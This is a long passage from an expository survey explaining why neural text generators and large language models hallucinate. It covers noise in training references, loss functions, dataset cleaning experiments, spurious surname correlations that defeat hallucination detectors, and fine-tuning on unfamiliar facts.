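ROUGE has still remained in use. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models, measured the overall quality of XSum summaries by the two-word sequences they shared with the references. It also cut each article off after 512 tokens, so a model could lose points for omitting a fact from text it never received.

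## How a generator learns the noise in its training pairs

The ideal model under log loss reproduces the data as collected, including any unsupported content in the references. The decoding method also affects how much of that content appears in the output.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains 100 biographies whose tables have no nationality field and give no hint of one. In the references, 50 people are American, 20 have some other nationality, and 30 have none stated. The references therefore make an unsupported claim 70 percent of the time. If we treat the other nationalities as a single option, the best model gives the three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and its average loss on this choice is

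−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 1.03.

A faithful model would leave the nationality out. Suppose it does so with probability 0.98 and gives each of the other two options 0.01. Its average loss is 3.23, about three times as high, so training moves the model away from faithful behaviour.

If the program samples from the best model, about 70 of 100 new biographies will state a nationality, as in the data. But the model reproduces only the rate of such claims, because the table has no information about who is American. Of the 50 people it describes as American, about 25 will have a reference biography that matches, 10 will have one with another nationality, and 15 will have one with none. If the program always picks the most likely option, it writes "American" every time, and the rate of unsupported claims rises from 70 to 100 percent.

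Now suppose that 50 references name no nationality, 35 say "American" and 15 name another. Sampling still produces an unsupported claim half the time, but always choosing the most likely option leaves the nationality out, so the noise the model has learned doesn't appear in the output. This can happen even when most references are noisy. If 30 references name no nationality and the other 70 are spread evenly over ten nationalities, each nationality has only 7 percent, and leaving it out is again the most likely option. How often a generator hallucinates therefore depends on both the share of divergent references in the dataset and whether their unsupported content keeps taking the same form.

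Kang and Hashimoto compared several ways of choosing words when generating news headlines. They asked crowd workers to rate how much of the information in each headline was in the article. Headlines sampled from the model's full distribution averaged 2.96, and human headlines averaged 3.63. Favouring likely words closed most of that gap, as headlines from beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial sentences at each step, averaged 3.51.

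The human rating also shows that noise can't be the whole problem. A model that matched the data perfectly would get about 3.63 under sampling, because it would add unsupported facts as often as the journalists did. The model's lower rating must come from its failure to match the data.

### Why a few invalid references cost so much

Log loss has no upper limit, and Kang and Hashimoto argue that this makes it sensitive to even a small share of invalid references. Suppose 5 of 100 references include the word "American" and the rest name no nationality. A model that gives "American" a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2 on each of the five. A model that gives it a probability of zero has an infinite average loss, however well it does on the other 95.

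They compare log loss with a criterion called distinguishability. Imagine a judge who receives a source and a text, and has to decide whether the text is a reference or the model's output. Each is equally likely. If e is the error rate of the best possible judge, the total variation distance between the model and the data is

TV = 1 − 2e.

The distance is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is never wrong. For the model that never writes "American", the judge can recognise a reference only in the 5 percent of cases where the reference names the nationality, so the distance is 0.05. In general, a model that assigns zero probability to a share c of the references and matches the rest as closely as it can has a distance of c and an infinite log loss.

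Pinsker's inequality relates the two criteria by TV² ≤ KL/2, where KL is the part of the log loss that a better model could remove. A model with a KL near zero is therefore hard to distinguish from the data. But a model can be nearly indistinguishable from the data and still have an infinite KL.

Kang and Hashimoto illustrate the difference between log loss and total variation distance by fitting one bell curve to two separate groups of data, the smaller of which is invalid. With a curve of fixed width, minimizing log loss puts the centre at the average of all the data. If 80 percent of the values lie around 0 and 20 percent around 15, the centre is at 3, where there is almost no data, so even the model's most likely output is a bad one. Minimizing total variation distance keeps the curve close to 0, without fitting the smaller group.

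This example exaggerates the problem for text because it uses a single bell curve, which can't cover two groups, while a neural generator can learn both kinds of headline. Distinguishability also doesn't measure faithfulness. A model that copies the data's noise exactly has a distance of 0, the best possible value, while in the first nationality example a model that never names a nationality has a distance of 0.7. Ignoring noise adds little to the distance only if the noise is rare.

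Kang and Hashimoto read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35 percent required facts that weren't in the article. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, so they accounted for 47 percent of the total loss. From this, they infer that much of a model's training has to go toward learning to hallucinate. Length may explain part of the difference, because a headline's loss is the sum over its words and an extra fact takes extra words. Kang and Hashimoto use the difference in loss to decide which examples to drop during training, a method they call loss truncation.

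### Likely phrases without support

The words a generator has already written can make a phrase likely even if the source doesn't support it. Li and colleagues give the example of an infobox for Frank Lino that lists his name, date of birth, birthplace in Brooklyn and a caption, "FBI surveillance photo". The generated sentence gets the date and Brooklyn right but adds that he "is an American criminal defense attorney".

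Much of this error comes from the way Wikipedia biographies open. After "is an American", the sentence nearly always continues with an occupation, so the model gives a very low probability to ending it there. The table lists no occupation, but the decoder still has to choose a next word. The caption may have made words about crime more likely, and "defense attorney" is a common continuation after "criminal". Decoding searches for a sequence with a high total probability, and that total does not distinguish words the source supports from words that merely fit the sentence.

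### Cleaning the E2E restaurant data

If the likelihood argument is right, a generator trained on cleaner pairs will make fewer errors. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) tested this in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, using E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions. Each input has up to eight attributes, and about 40 percent of the descriptions don't match their inputs, according to an earlier manual estimate.

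Dušek and colleagues kept the descriptions and corrected the inputs to match. For example, the input for a coffee shop called Cotto gives its location as the riverside, but one worker's description put it in the city centre and left out the price. A script that recognises attributes by their typical wording changed the location in the input and deleted the price. The researchers checked 200 corrected pairs and found that the script had made mistakes in 19.5 percent of them.

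The measure of success was the slot error rate, the number of added, missing and wrong attributes in the outputs divided by the number of attributes in the inputs. The main system, TGen, is a standard network that turns the attributes into a sentence. It can also use a reranker, which selects the sentence that seems to match the input best from among the most likely ones.

On the original test set, cleaning the training data cut TGen's error rate from 4.27 to 0.12 percent with the reranker, a reduction of 97 percent, and from 15.94 to 0.97 percent without it. Cleaning therefore helped more than the reranker did. Dušek and colleagues also corrected only one kind of noise at a time. These are the results for TGen without the reranker, in percent and averaged over five training runs. "All" includes wrong values:

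| Training data | Original test: added | Missing | All | Cleaned test: added | Missing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 15.94 | 0.34 | 9.81 | 10.31 |
| Omissions corrected | 0.14 | 2.26 | 2.61 | 0.43 | 2.84 | 3.52 |
| Additions corrected | 0.01 | 13.08 | 13.09 | 0.02 | 11.58 | 11.62 |
| Both corrected | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.31 | 1.72 |

The 97 percent improvement comes almost entirely from fewer missing attributes, not from less hallucination. TGen rarely added an attribute, even when trained on the noisy data. One reason is that many test inputs already contain all eight attributes, which leaves none to add. The script also can't detect invented facts outside those eight attributes.

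The numbers for additions are small, but they support the likelihood argument. Correcting only the additions in the training data cut additions in the output from 0.34 to 0.02 percent on the cleaned test set, while omissions stayed common. Correcting only the omissions reduced omissions, but it reduced additions only with the reranker, although Dušek and colleagues write that it reduced both kinds of error. Without the reranker, additions rose slightly, possibly because a system that mentions more attributes has more chances to mention a wrong one.

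Cleaning also raised the number of distinct inputs in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362, so a system might improve just because it has learned from more combinations of attributes. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy mattered more than variety, but they left it to later work to separate the two effects. The error rate of their other system, SC-LSTM, fell only from 31.51 to 29.37 percent, so it had apparently failed to learn the task from either version of the data.

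Researchers have also cleaned noisier datasets, with mixed results. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) searched references for names and other entities missing from their sources. Deleting the sentences that contained them lowered the hallucination rate by 26.8 percent on the CNN summaries. On XSum, which has far more unsupported content, dropping whole examples worked best, but it lowered the rate by only 3.3 percent. A filter that checks only entities may leave much of XSum's noise in place. For basketball reports, *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* found that models stated facts more accurately when trained on a purified version of RotoWire, but this version was also larger.

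### Amplification in dialogue models

A generator may also hallucinate more often than the people who wrote its training data. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, studied three datasets of conversations in which one speaker receives a short text about the topic and is supposed to use it. They fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and two linguists judged 200 responses from each source. The table gives the percentage of responses that were at least partly unsupported by the text:

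| Author of the responses | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2, a general language model, exceeded the human rate by 15 to 19 points on every dataset. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.0 percent of its responses had no supported content, compared with 19.7 percent of human responses. Dziri and colleagues say in their text that this share rose by 19.2 percent, but that is the increase in the overall rate.

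DoHA's increase of 6.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia is less clear, because with 200 responses per sample it could be due to chance. Crowd workers who judged 4,000 human responses from that dataset found 74.4 percent unsupported. Using that figure as the baseline would make GPT-2's increase much smaller, although different judges may apply different standards. The definition of hallucination is also broad enough to include opinions and feelings, which account for about half of the unsupported human responses, so a chatbot that says it loves a film counts as hallucinating.

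Decoding, the choice of words at generation time, could cause amplification even in a model that matches its data perfectly. Dziri and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely words until their probabilities reach a set total, here 0.6, and samples only from those. If the model faced a single choice between an unsupported continuation with a probability of 0.62 and a supported one with 0.38, it would always take the unsupported one. Real responses involve many choices among many words, so this calculation only shows that the effect is possible. Dziri and colleagues offer several explanations, including decoding, but tested none of them.

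CTRL, a version of GPT-2, shows that a generator can avoid amplifying the noise in its training pairs. It receives extra tokens that steer it towards objective and supported responses, and on Wizard of Wikipedia it hallucinated much less than people did. But 42 percent of its responses there were supported but unhelpful, mostly because they copied the text and ignored the conversation.

### Hallucination after training on cleaned references

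Filippova attributes hallucination mainly to imperfect training data. If this is right, a generator trained on faithful references should rarely hallucinate. The ToTTo dataset can be used to test this because annotators removed unsupported phrases from its references.

Parikh and colleagues trained two BERT-based generators on the cleaned dataset and had people judge 500 outputs from each. The judges found 76.2 and 73.6 percent of the outputs faithful, compared with 93.6 percent of the references. If the generators had only reproduced the noise left in the references, about 6 percent of their outputs would have been unfaithful, rather than 24 and 26 percent, so most of these errors need another explanation. They did not train a generator on the uncorrected sentences, however, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors the cleaning prevented.

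Some errors resemble the likely phrases in the Frank Lino example. In one reference, the rugby team Western Province lost to Transvaal 17–6 in the 1939 Currie Cup. The generator wrote that this was the first Currie Cup and that Western Province won. The source supported neither claim, but "first" and "winning" are common words in sentences about sport.

One of the two generators was pretrained on Wikipedia, and the other only on books. Wikipedia contains the original, uncorrected sentences, so the first generator may have picked up noise from them. On tables with unfamiliar column headings, its outputs were faithful 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for the books-only generator. On familiar tables, the generator pretrained on Wikipedia did slightly better than the other.

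### Facts missing from the input

A generator's input can lack information it needs even after unsupported phrases are removed from the reference. Generators trained on ToTTo normally receive only the cells an annotator highlighted, plus their headings. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, traced errors in texts about politics to such inputs.

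In one table, Eleanor Holmes Norton wins an election to the United States House of Representatives with 90 percent of the vote, and Sprague Simonds gets 7.54 percent. The highlighted cells include both names but only Simonds's percentage. Llama 2, a large language model, wrote that Norton had won with 7.54 percent and invented a figure of 22.38 percent for Simonds. When the researchers added the missing cells, the model reported both results correctly.

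They also split cells that contained several facts, such as a candidate's name, party and share of the vote, and replaced obscure headings like "±" with words. They then ran the models again on the corrected inputs and counted the factual errors:

| Model | Inputs | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 210 | 134 | 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 210 | 95 | 41 | 57% |
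| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 40 | 50 | 24 | 52% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 40 | 45 | 11 | 76% |

The researchers fine-tuned the T5 models on ToTTo but only prompted Llama 2, so noise in ToTTo's references can't explain Llama 2's errors. At least half of those errors disappeared once the input was clear and complete.

These percentages don't apply to ToTTo as a whole because all 210 inputs came from cases where a T5 model had made an error. T5-base made errors in 17 percent of its outputs and T5-large in 11 percent. Any change to such an input might remove an error by chance, and the study didn't compare its changes with irrelevant ones. Some errors also disappeared only because the new output left the fact out.

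Missing input and unsupported content are partly the same problem. If a reference gives Norton's 90 percent and the input doesn't, one can call the reference noisy or the input incomplete. Dušek and colleagues cleaned E2E by correcting its inputs. Training on such a pair teaches a model to state facts it hasn't received, and it can do the same when the input for a new table is incomplete. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) attributes the remaining factual errors in its basketball reports to missing background knowledge.

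### Errors that lead to more errors

Teacher forcing trains a generator to predict each word from the correct preceding words, so it never learns how to continue from its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue from its own output, and researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a "snowball effect" in which one wrong word leads to others.

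Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination. They used minimum risk training, in which the model generates translations during training and learns to prefer those that score well, so it also learns from its own words. A model trained this way hallucinated less than one trained in the usual way when the test texts came from a different field than the training texts. They conclude that exposure bias is "partially to blame".

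They suspect that the usual training makes a model rely too much on the words it has already written and too little on the source. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that they did not measure this reliance directly. Their evidence also concerns unfamiliar kinds of text, whereas WikiBio's test tables are much like its training tables, so exposure bias may matter less for the hallucinations that Filippova studied.

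### Doctors' summaries and large language models

Large language models can already write a summary from a prompt, so researchers can compare their behaviour before and after they learn from noisy references. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. The model turns the notes on a hospital stay into a summary for the patient. Doctors wrote the reference summaries, and they often included facts they knew from outside the notes.

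Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in the summaries that the model wrote from a prompt alone, and 57 after fine-tuning on the doctors' summaries. Statements that contradicted the notes went from 8 to 7, but unsupported statements rose from 21 to 50, including an increase from 2 to 11 in unsupported medical procedures. One would expect this if the model had learned from the doctors to add facts that aren't in the notes. Fine-tuning also made the summaries more fluent, so a reader would have had less reason to distrust them.

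The study did not compare the original references with cleaned ones, but Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had done so with an older model in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. Two final-year medical students marked every unsupported or wrong statement in 100 summaries written by doctors, and the researchers removed or replaced these statements by hand. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on either the original or the cleaned summaries. The model averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary after training on the originals and 1.55 after training on the cleaned ones. It left out about as many important facts in both cases, so it did not become more faithful just by writing less.

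The test covered only 20 patients, and the numbers varied widely between them. If the two sets of summaries are treated as independent samples, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own. If the measured difference is accurate, cleaning removed 40 percent of the hallucinations, but the other 60 percent remained even though the model had learned the task from cleaned summaries. That doesn't fit the view that noise in the training pairs is the main cause. The view may still be right for smaller generators that learn everything from a dataset like WikiBio.

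Noisy examples in a prompt may increase hallucinations even without training. Hegselmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 averaged 0.70 hallucinations per summary when its prompt included five original sample summaries, 0.40 when the samples were cleaned, and 0.45 with no samples. Newer models also hallucinate on this task without being trained on its references. In the 2026 study, GPT-5 produced 36 hallucinations from a prompt alone, more than the much smaller Llama 3.1 did before fine-tuning.

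## Wrong facts supplied by association in large language models

Readers can check a generated biography against the table it was generated from. A large language model asked for somebody's birthplace usually has no such table and relies on what it learned in training. Its answer can be false even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Suppose the training text covers 100 people whose surnames end in "kov", and 90 of them were born in Russia. Learning this pattern lowers the model's log loss, just as learning to guess nationalities did for a generator whose tables lacked them. If asked where another person with such a surname was born, the model will probably answer "Russia", and it will be wrong for one person in ten. Surname and birthplace both depend on where the family comes from, but the surname doesn't cause the birthplace, so the association is spurious in the sense of Kaushik,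 Hovy and Lipton. Many surnames are less informative. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the example of "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries.

### Synthetic people with informative surnames

Nobody can set the strength of such a correlation in real text, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. A program wrote these facts into sentences using varied templates. One profile begins "Gracie Tessa Howell is born in Camden, NJ."

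The program links each surname to one value of an attribute, such as one birth city. A person gets the linked value with probability ρ, and otherwise a value drawn at random from all the possible ones. If there are k possible values, the share of people who have the value linked to their surname is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With 100 cities, a number chosen here for illustration, the share is 1 percent when ρ = 0 and 90.1 percent when ρ = 0.9.

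The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on 10,000 of the people, using 50 templates for each. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 of these people. For people who were not in the training data, the models' answers matched the value linked to the surname more often as ρ rose.

### Why detectors miss these guesses

Many methods for detecting hallucinations assume that a model is less certain when it guesses. They can measure uncertainty with perplexity, which is low when the model gave the words of its answer a high probability, or with entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible words.

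Suppose a model has learned the frequencies above and each of the 100 cities is a single token. For an unfamiliar person and ρ = 0, it gives each city a probability of 1 percent, and the entropy is 4.6. For a memorised birthplace, it gives one city nearly all the probability and the entropy is close to 0, so the two cases are easy to separate. With ρ = 0.9, the model's guess for an unfamiliar person has a probability of 90.1 percent, and the entropy is only 0.78. Since a model's confidence in memorised facts also varies, these measures will no longer separate some guesses from memorised facts.

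Wang and colleagues tested five detectors. Three use the model's probabilities, one uses its attention patterns, and one is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations. They took 2,000 people from the training data and changed their middle names to create people absent from the training data. They asked the model for each person's birthplace and tested whether the detectors could separate answers about the original people from answers about the altered ones.

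Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most did poorly at 0.9. The altered names make this a hard test, because a model could ignore the middle name and give the original person's birthplace, but that would also have hurt detection at ρ = 0. The detectors failed in the same way on SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model further trained on the profiles and ordinary web text. For that model, the researchers compared known people with random new ones instead of changing middle names.

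The test counts every answer about an invented newcomer as a hallucination, because that person has no birthplace. If the newcomers had come from the same population as the training data, a model that inferred birthplace from surname would have been correct for 90 percent of them at ρ = 0.9. The experiment therefore measures how well detectors separate memorised facts from guesses, rather than true answers from false ones.

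Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend measuring calibration to detect errors that a model repeats with high confidence. An engineer groups answers by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. This comparison wouldn't expose the surname guesses of a well-calibrated model, because the model would be about 90 percent confident in them and about 90 percent of them would be correct. It also can't identify which answers are wrong, because it evaluates them in groups.

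### Training a model to refuse

Engineers can also train a model to say "I don't know". Wang and colleagues used this answer for questions about unfamiliar people, which made up 12 percent of the fine-tuning data. They tested models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 people from the training data and 5,000 unfamiliar people with a similar mix of names.

As ρ rose, the models correctly answered fewer questions about the known people and refused fewer questions about the unfamiliar ones. They almost never gave a wrong fact about a known person, and nearly all the lost accuracy came from answering "I don't know." A general tendency to answer more often would have reduced these refusals, so the models had apparently become worse at telling the two groups apart.

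One possible reason is that memorising individuals reduces the loss less when the correlation is strong. In the example with 100 cities, memorising a birthplace reduces the average loss by 4.6 when ρ = 0, but by only 0.78 when ρ = 0.9, because the surname already accounts for the rest. A model with weaker memories of individuals would have less information for deciding whether to refuse.

Larger models did no better. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call these hallucinations "immune to model scaling", but the refusal tests cover only a tenfold range of sizes, and commercial models can be far larger than 1 billion parameters. A model trained to refuse questions about some attributes of unfamiliar people also did not learn to refuse questions about the others.

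The wording of a question can also act as a cue, as a name can. In a further experiment, the researchers linked the wording of a question to a person's profession. Perplexity was an almost perfect detector without this link but a poor one when the link was strong. The model could use familiar wording in place of the facts, as with the sentence patterns that Shaib and colleagues studied.

### Memory and generalisation in kernel regression

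Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about kernel regression, which is much simpler than a language model. This method predicts the label of a new point from the labels of the training points, and a function called the kernel determines how strongly each training point affects the prediction. A point can stand for a person's name, and its label, +1 or −1, for one of two birthplaces.

The points lie on a sphere. In one region, 99 percent of the labels are +1, and in another, 99 percent are −1. These two regions represent surnames that predict the birthplace. Elsewhere, the two labels are equally common, so a model can only memorise them one by one. The best prediction for an unseen point is the average label around it, which is 0.98, −0.98 or 0. A detector treats the size of the prediction as confidence and flags a hallucination when that confidence is below a fixed threshold.

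The main condition of the theorem is "benign overfitting", which means the model fits every training label exactly, including the random ones, and still predicts new labels almost as well as possible. One kernel that allows this is the sum of a smooth function and a narrow spike. The smooth part learns the average label in each region, and the spike corrects the prediction at each training point. An unseen point in the random region has no spike, so its prediction is close to 0 and the detector flags it. In the other two regions, the smooth part alone gives a prediction close to 0.98 or −0.98. With enough training data, an unseen point there passes any threshold below 0.98.

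A very narrow kernel would make detection trivial, because it memorises the training points and predicts 0 almost everywhere else, but it would learn nothing about new people. A model trained with a penalty on complexity learns the averages but doesn't retain the random labels, so it can't separate training points from unseen ones in the random region.

The theorem doesn't rule out using a small difference in confidence to tell training points from unseen ones. A model that fits its training labels exactly has predictions of size 1 at the training points, so a threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate them from unseen points at 0.98. Ordinary variation in confidence would probably hide so small a difference. More importantly, a prediction of 0.98 is correct for 99 percent of the new points in that region. The theorem establishes that confidence can't distinguish remembering from a reliable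 inference, and the harm comes from applying that inference to the few people who are exceptions.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, including Transformers, because extremely wide networks behave like kernel regression under certain training conditions. The result is closer to an analogy for actual language models. Wang and colleagues also trained a small neural network on data like the theorem's, and detection became steadily worse as the correlated regions grew.

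### Co-occurrence and confidence in real models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. Since nobody knows ρ for real training data, they measured how often the people, places and other entities in the question occur in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the answer:

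overlap = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one).

The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by overlap. In the groups with more overlap, the models rated their own confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently. They also applied the detectors from the synthetic experiments to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3, whose internal workings are accessible. All the detectors did worse as overlap increased, and in the group with the most overlap, most were barely better than chance.

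The model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The term "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the ACM and 0.0099 with the Academy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model fell back on a general association between computer scientists and the ACM. But Adve's name also has more overlap with the ACM (0.0006) than with the Academy (0.0002), so the model may have been using text about her rather than about her profession.

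The example shows why overlap is only a proxy for a spurious correlation. Paris and France appear together in many articles because one is the capital of the other, and a model should use that association. High overlap may also mark well-documented subjects, which a model has good reason to be confident about. The confidence averages appear to include correct answers, which makes this explanation more likely. This explanation accounts less easily for why detectors get worse, but the groups may also differ in the kinds of question they contain. The researchers did not vary the overlap while holding the question fixed, so the evidence from real models is correlational.

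Two studies from 2026 suggest that simple associations can't explain every error. One of them, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tests whether models choose the more famous of two scientists when they don't know the answer. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3 percent of the questions. If fame caused the errors, this share should have been higher among the hallucinated answers, but it was 44.6 to 57.1 percent, depending on the model and setting.

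*NameBERT* (2026) examines 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answers are people's names. GPT-4o got 33.6 percent of them right, and its wrong names had roughly the same mix of nationalities as the correct answers, so it apparently did not generally replace unfamiliar foreign names with English ones. It could still have relied on association, because a model that used clues in each question to choose a name of a plausible nationality could produce the same overall mix.

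### Errors on facts without a pattern

The errors on birthdays that Kalai and colleagues proved unavoidable for a calibrated model need no correlation at all. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier that labels statements valid or invalid. Half of the statements in the test come from the true training distribution and half are random errors. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it more probability than a threshold of one divided by the number of possible errors. Ignoring some details about prompts, the result is

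error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often training examples and the model's own outputs have probabilities above the threshold. If the two rates differ, raising or lowering the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the log loss, so training tends to keep δ small. A model that can't distinguish the right date from wrong ones will therefore often generate a wrong one.

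Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. The share of birthdays that occur once in the training data therefore sets a minimum for the errors on birthdays.

The proof about birthdays assumes that the correct answers are random and independent, as when ρ = 0 in the synthetic data. A correlation makes guessing more accurate. With 100 cities, a model that always picks the most likely one is wrong about 99 percent of unfamiliar people when ρ = 0, and about 10 percent when ρ = 0.9. The remaining errors are harder to find because the model gives them with the same confidence as its correct guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.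 A consistency check would have caught those errors, but a guess based on a surname is likely to be the same each time.

What counts as a hallucination also depends on the definition. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents can contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Wang and colleagues similarly count all guesses about unfamiliar people as hallucinations.

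Kalai and colleagues also explain why guessing survives the later stages of training. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. An answer with a 90 percent chance of being right averages 0.8 points when t = 0.5 and −1 point when t = 0.95. A surname guess would still raise the expected score under all but the strictest rules, and a user who accepts one error in ten might want it.

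### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

A model can also start giving wrong answers to questions it previously answered correctly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on true facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times with different example questions in the prompt. They called a fact "Unknown" if the model never produced the correct answer, and grouped the other facts by how reliably the model answered correctly.

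The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, it had learned few of them, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all and did worse on other questions. The researchers summarised the effect on test accuracy, in percent, as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share Unknown and learned),

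where both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them costs about 4 points, in line with a measured fall from 43.0 to 38.8 percent. The damage was greatest when all the examples were Unknown. Accuracy on the facts that the model had known best then fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent at the end.

Replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered was 61.8 percent at both points. But at the early stopping point it answered only 58.7 percent of the questions, so it was right on 36 percent of the whole test, compared with 43 percent before the change. Some of the new refusals must have replaced correct answers.

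Gekhman and colleagues suggest that Unknown examples teach a model to produce answers that its knowledge doesn't support. The damage also extended, to a lesser degree, to types of question absent from the training data. They tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) later found the same decline in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest of these models, accuracy on facts known before fine-tuning peaked at 93 percent and then fell by about 15 points.

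Kaplan and colleagues argue that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. They trained the model to place invented locations in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. They also made intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of a name with parts of an identifier. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts, with similarity measured inside the model before fine-tuning:

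| New names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Teaching the model a million new facts caused a loss of 39 points when the facts used invented names and at most 4 when they used identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues think of the model as a memory in which similar names share storage, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the similarity of the two names.

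The experiment doesn't fully separate learned guessing from interference. Every version trained the model to answer the same number of questions whose answers it couldn't have known, so if the model had simply learned to guess, the losses should have been similar. But a model might learn to guess only when a question resembles those in training, and ordinary city names resemble "Bergadena" much more than they resemble an identifier.

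Kaplan and colleagues tested a remedy that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy while the model learns new facts. This reduced the loss on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The remedy protects what the earlier copy could answer, so it offers no obvious protection against a surname guess that the copy would also have made.

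An engineer can test for some of these causes separately. If the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, the later training damaged its recall. If it never did and its answers vary between attempts, it is probably guessing at a fact that follows no pattern. A wrong answer that stays the same may come from an association. Changing only the surname in the question would help to test this. If the answer changes to a place typical of the new surname, the model was using the name as a cue. Such edits would provide causal evidence, which the comparison of Wikipedia articles can't.

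## Ways to train a generator on noisy pairs

Correcting references by hand, as annotators did for ToTTo, is too expensive for a dataset with hundreds of thousands of pairs. The alternatives are to change the pairs automatically, add something to the generator's input, alter the loss, or rebuild the decoder. Most of these methods first require estimating which references, or which words in them, the source doesn't support.

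### Two noise scores

Filippova gives every pair in WikiBio a noise score between 0 and 1, and proposes two ways to compute it. The first counts shared words. If Wₓ is the set of words in the source and Wᵧ the set of words in the reference, then

word-overlap score = 1 − |Wᵧ ∩ Wₓ| / |Wᵧ|.

Her example is a first and last name followed by "is a french writer". Three of the six words (the two names and "writer") are in the table, so the score is 0.5. "Is" and "a" count as unsupported too, but this does little harm because nearly every reference contains such words. Paraphrases are a bigger problem. If a table has a field called "spouse" and the reference uses "married", then "married" counts as noise.

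The second score compares two networks with the same architecture. The conditional model is an ordinary generator that receives the source. The unconditional model trains on the references alone, so it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Both models go through the reference with teacher forcing, and a token counts as noise if the conditional model's top prediction is wrong and the unconditional model gave the correct token a higher probability:

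language-model score = (tokens that meet both conditions) / (all tokens in the reference).

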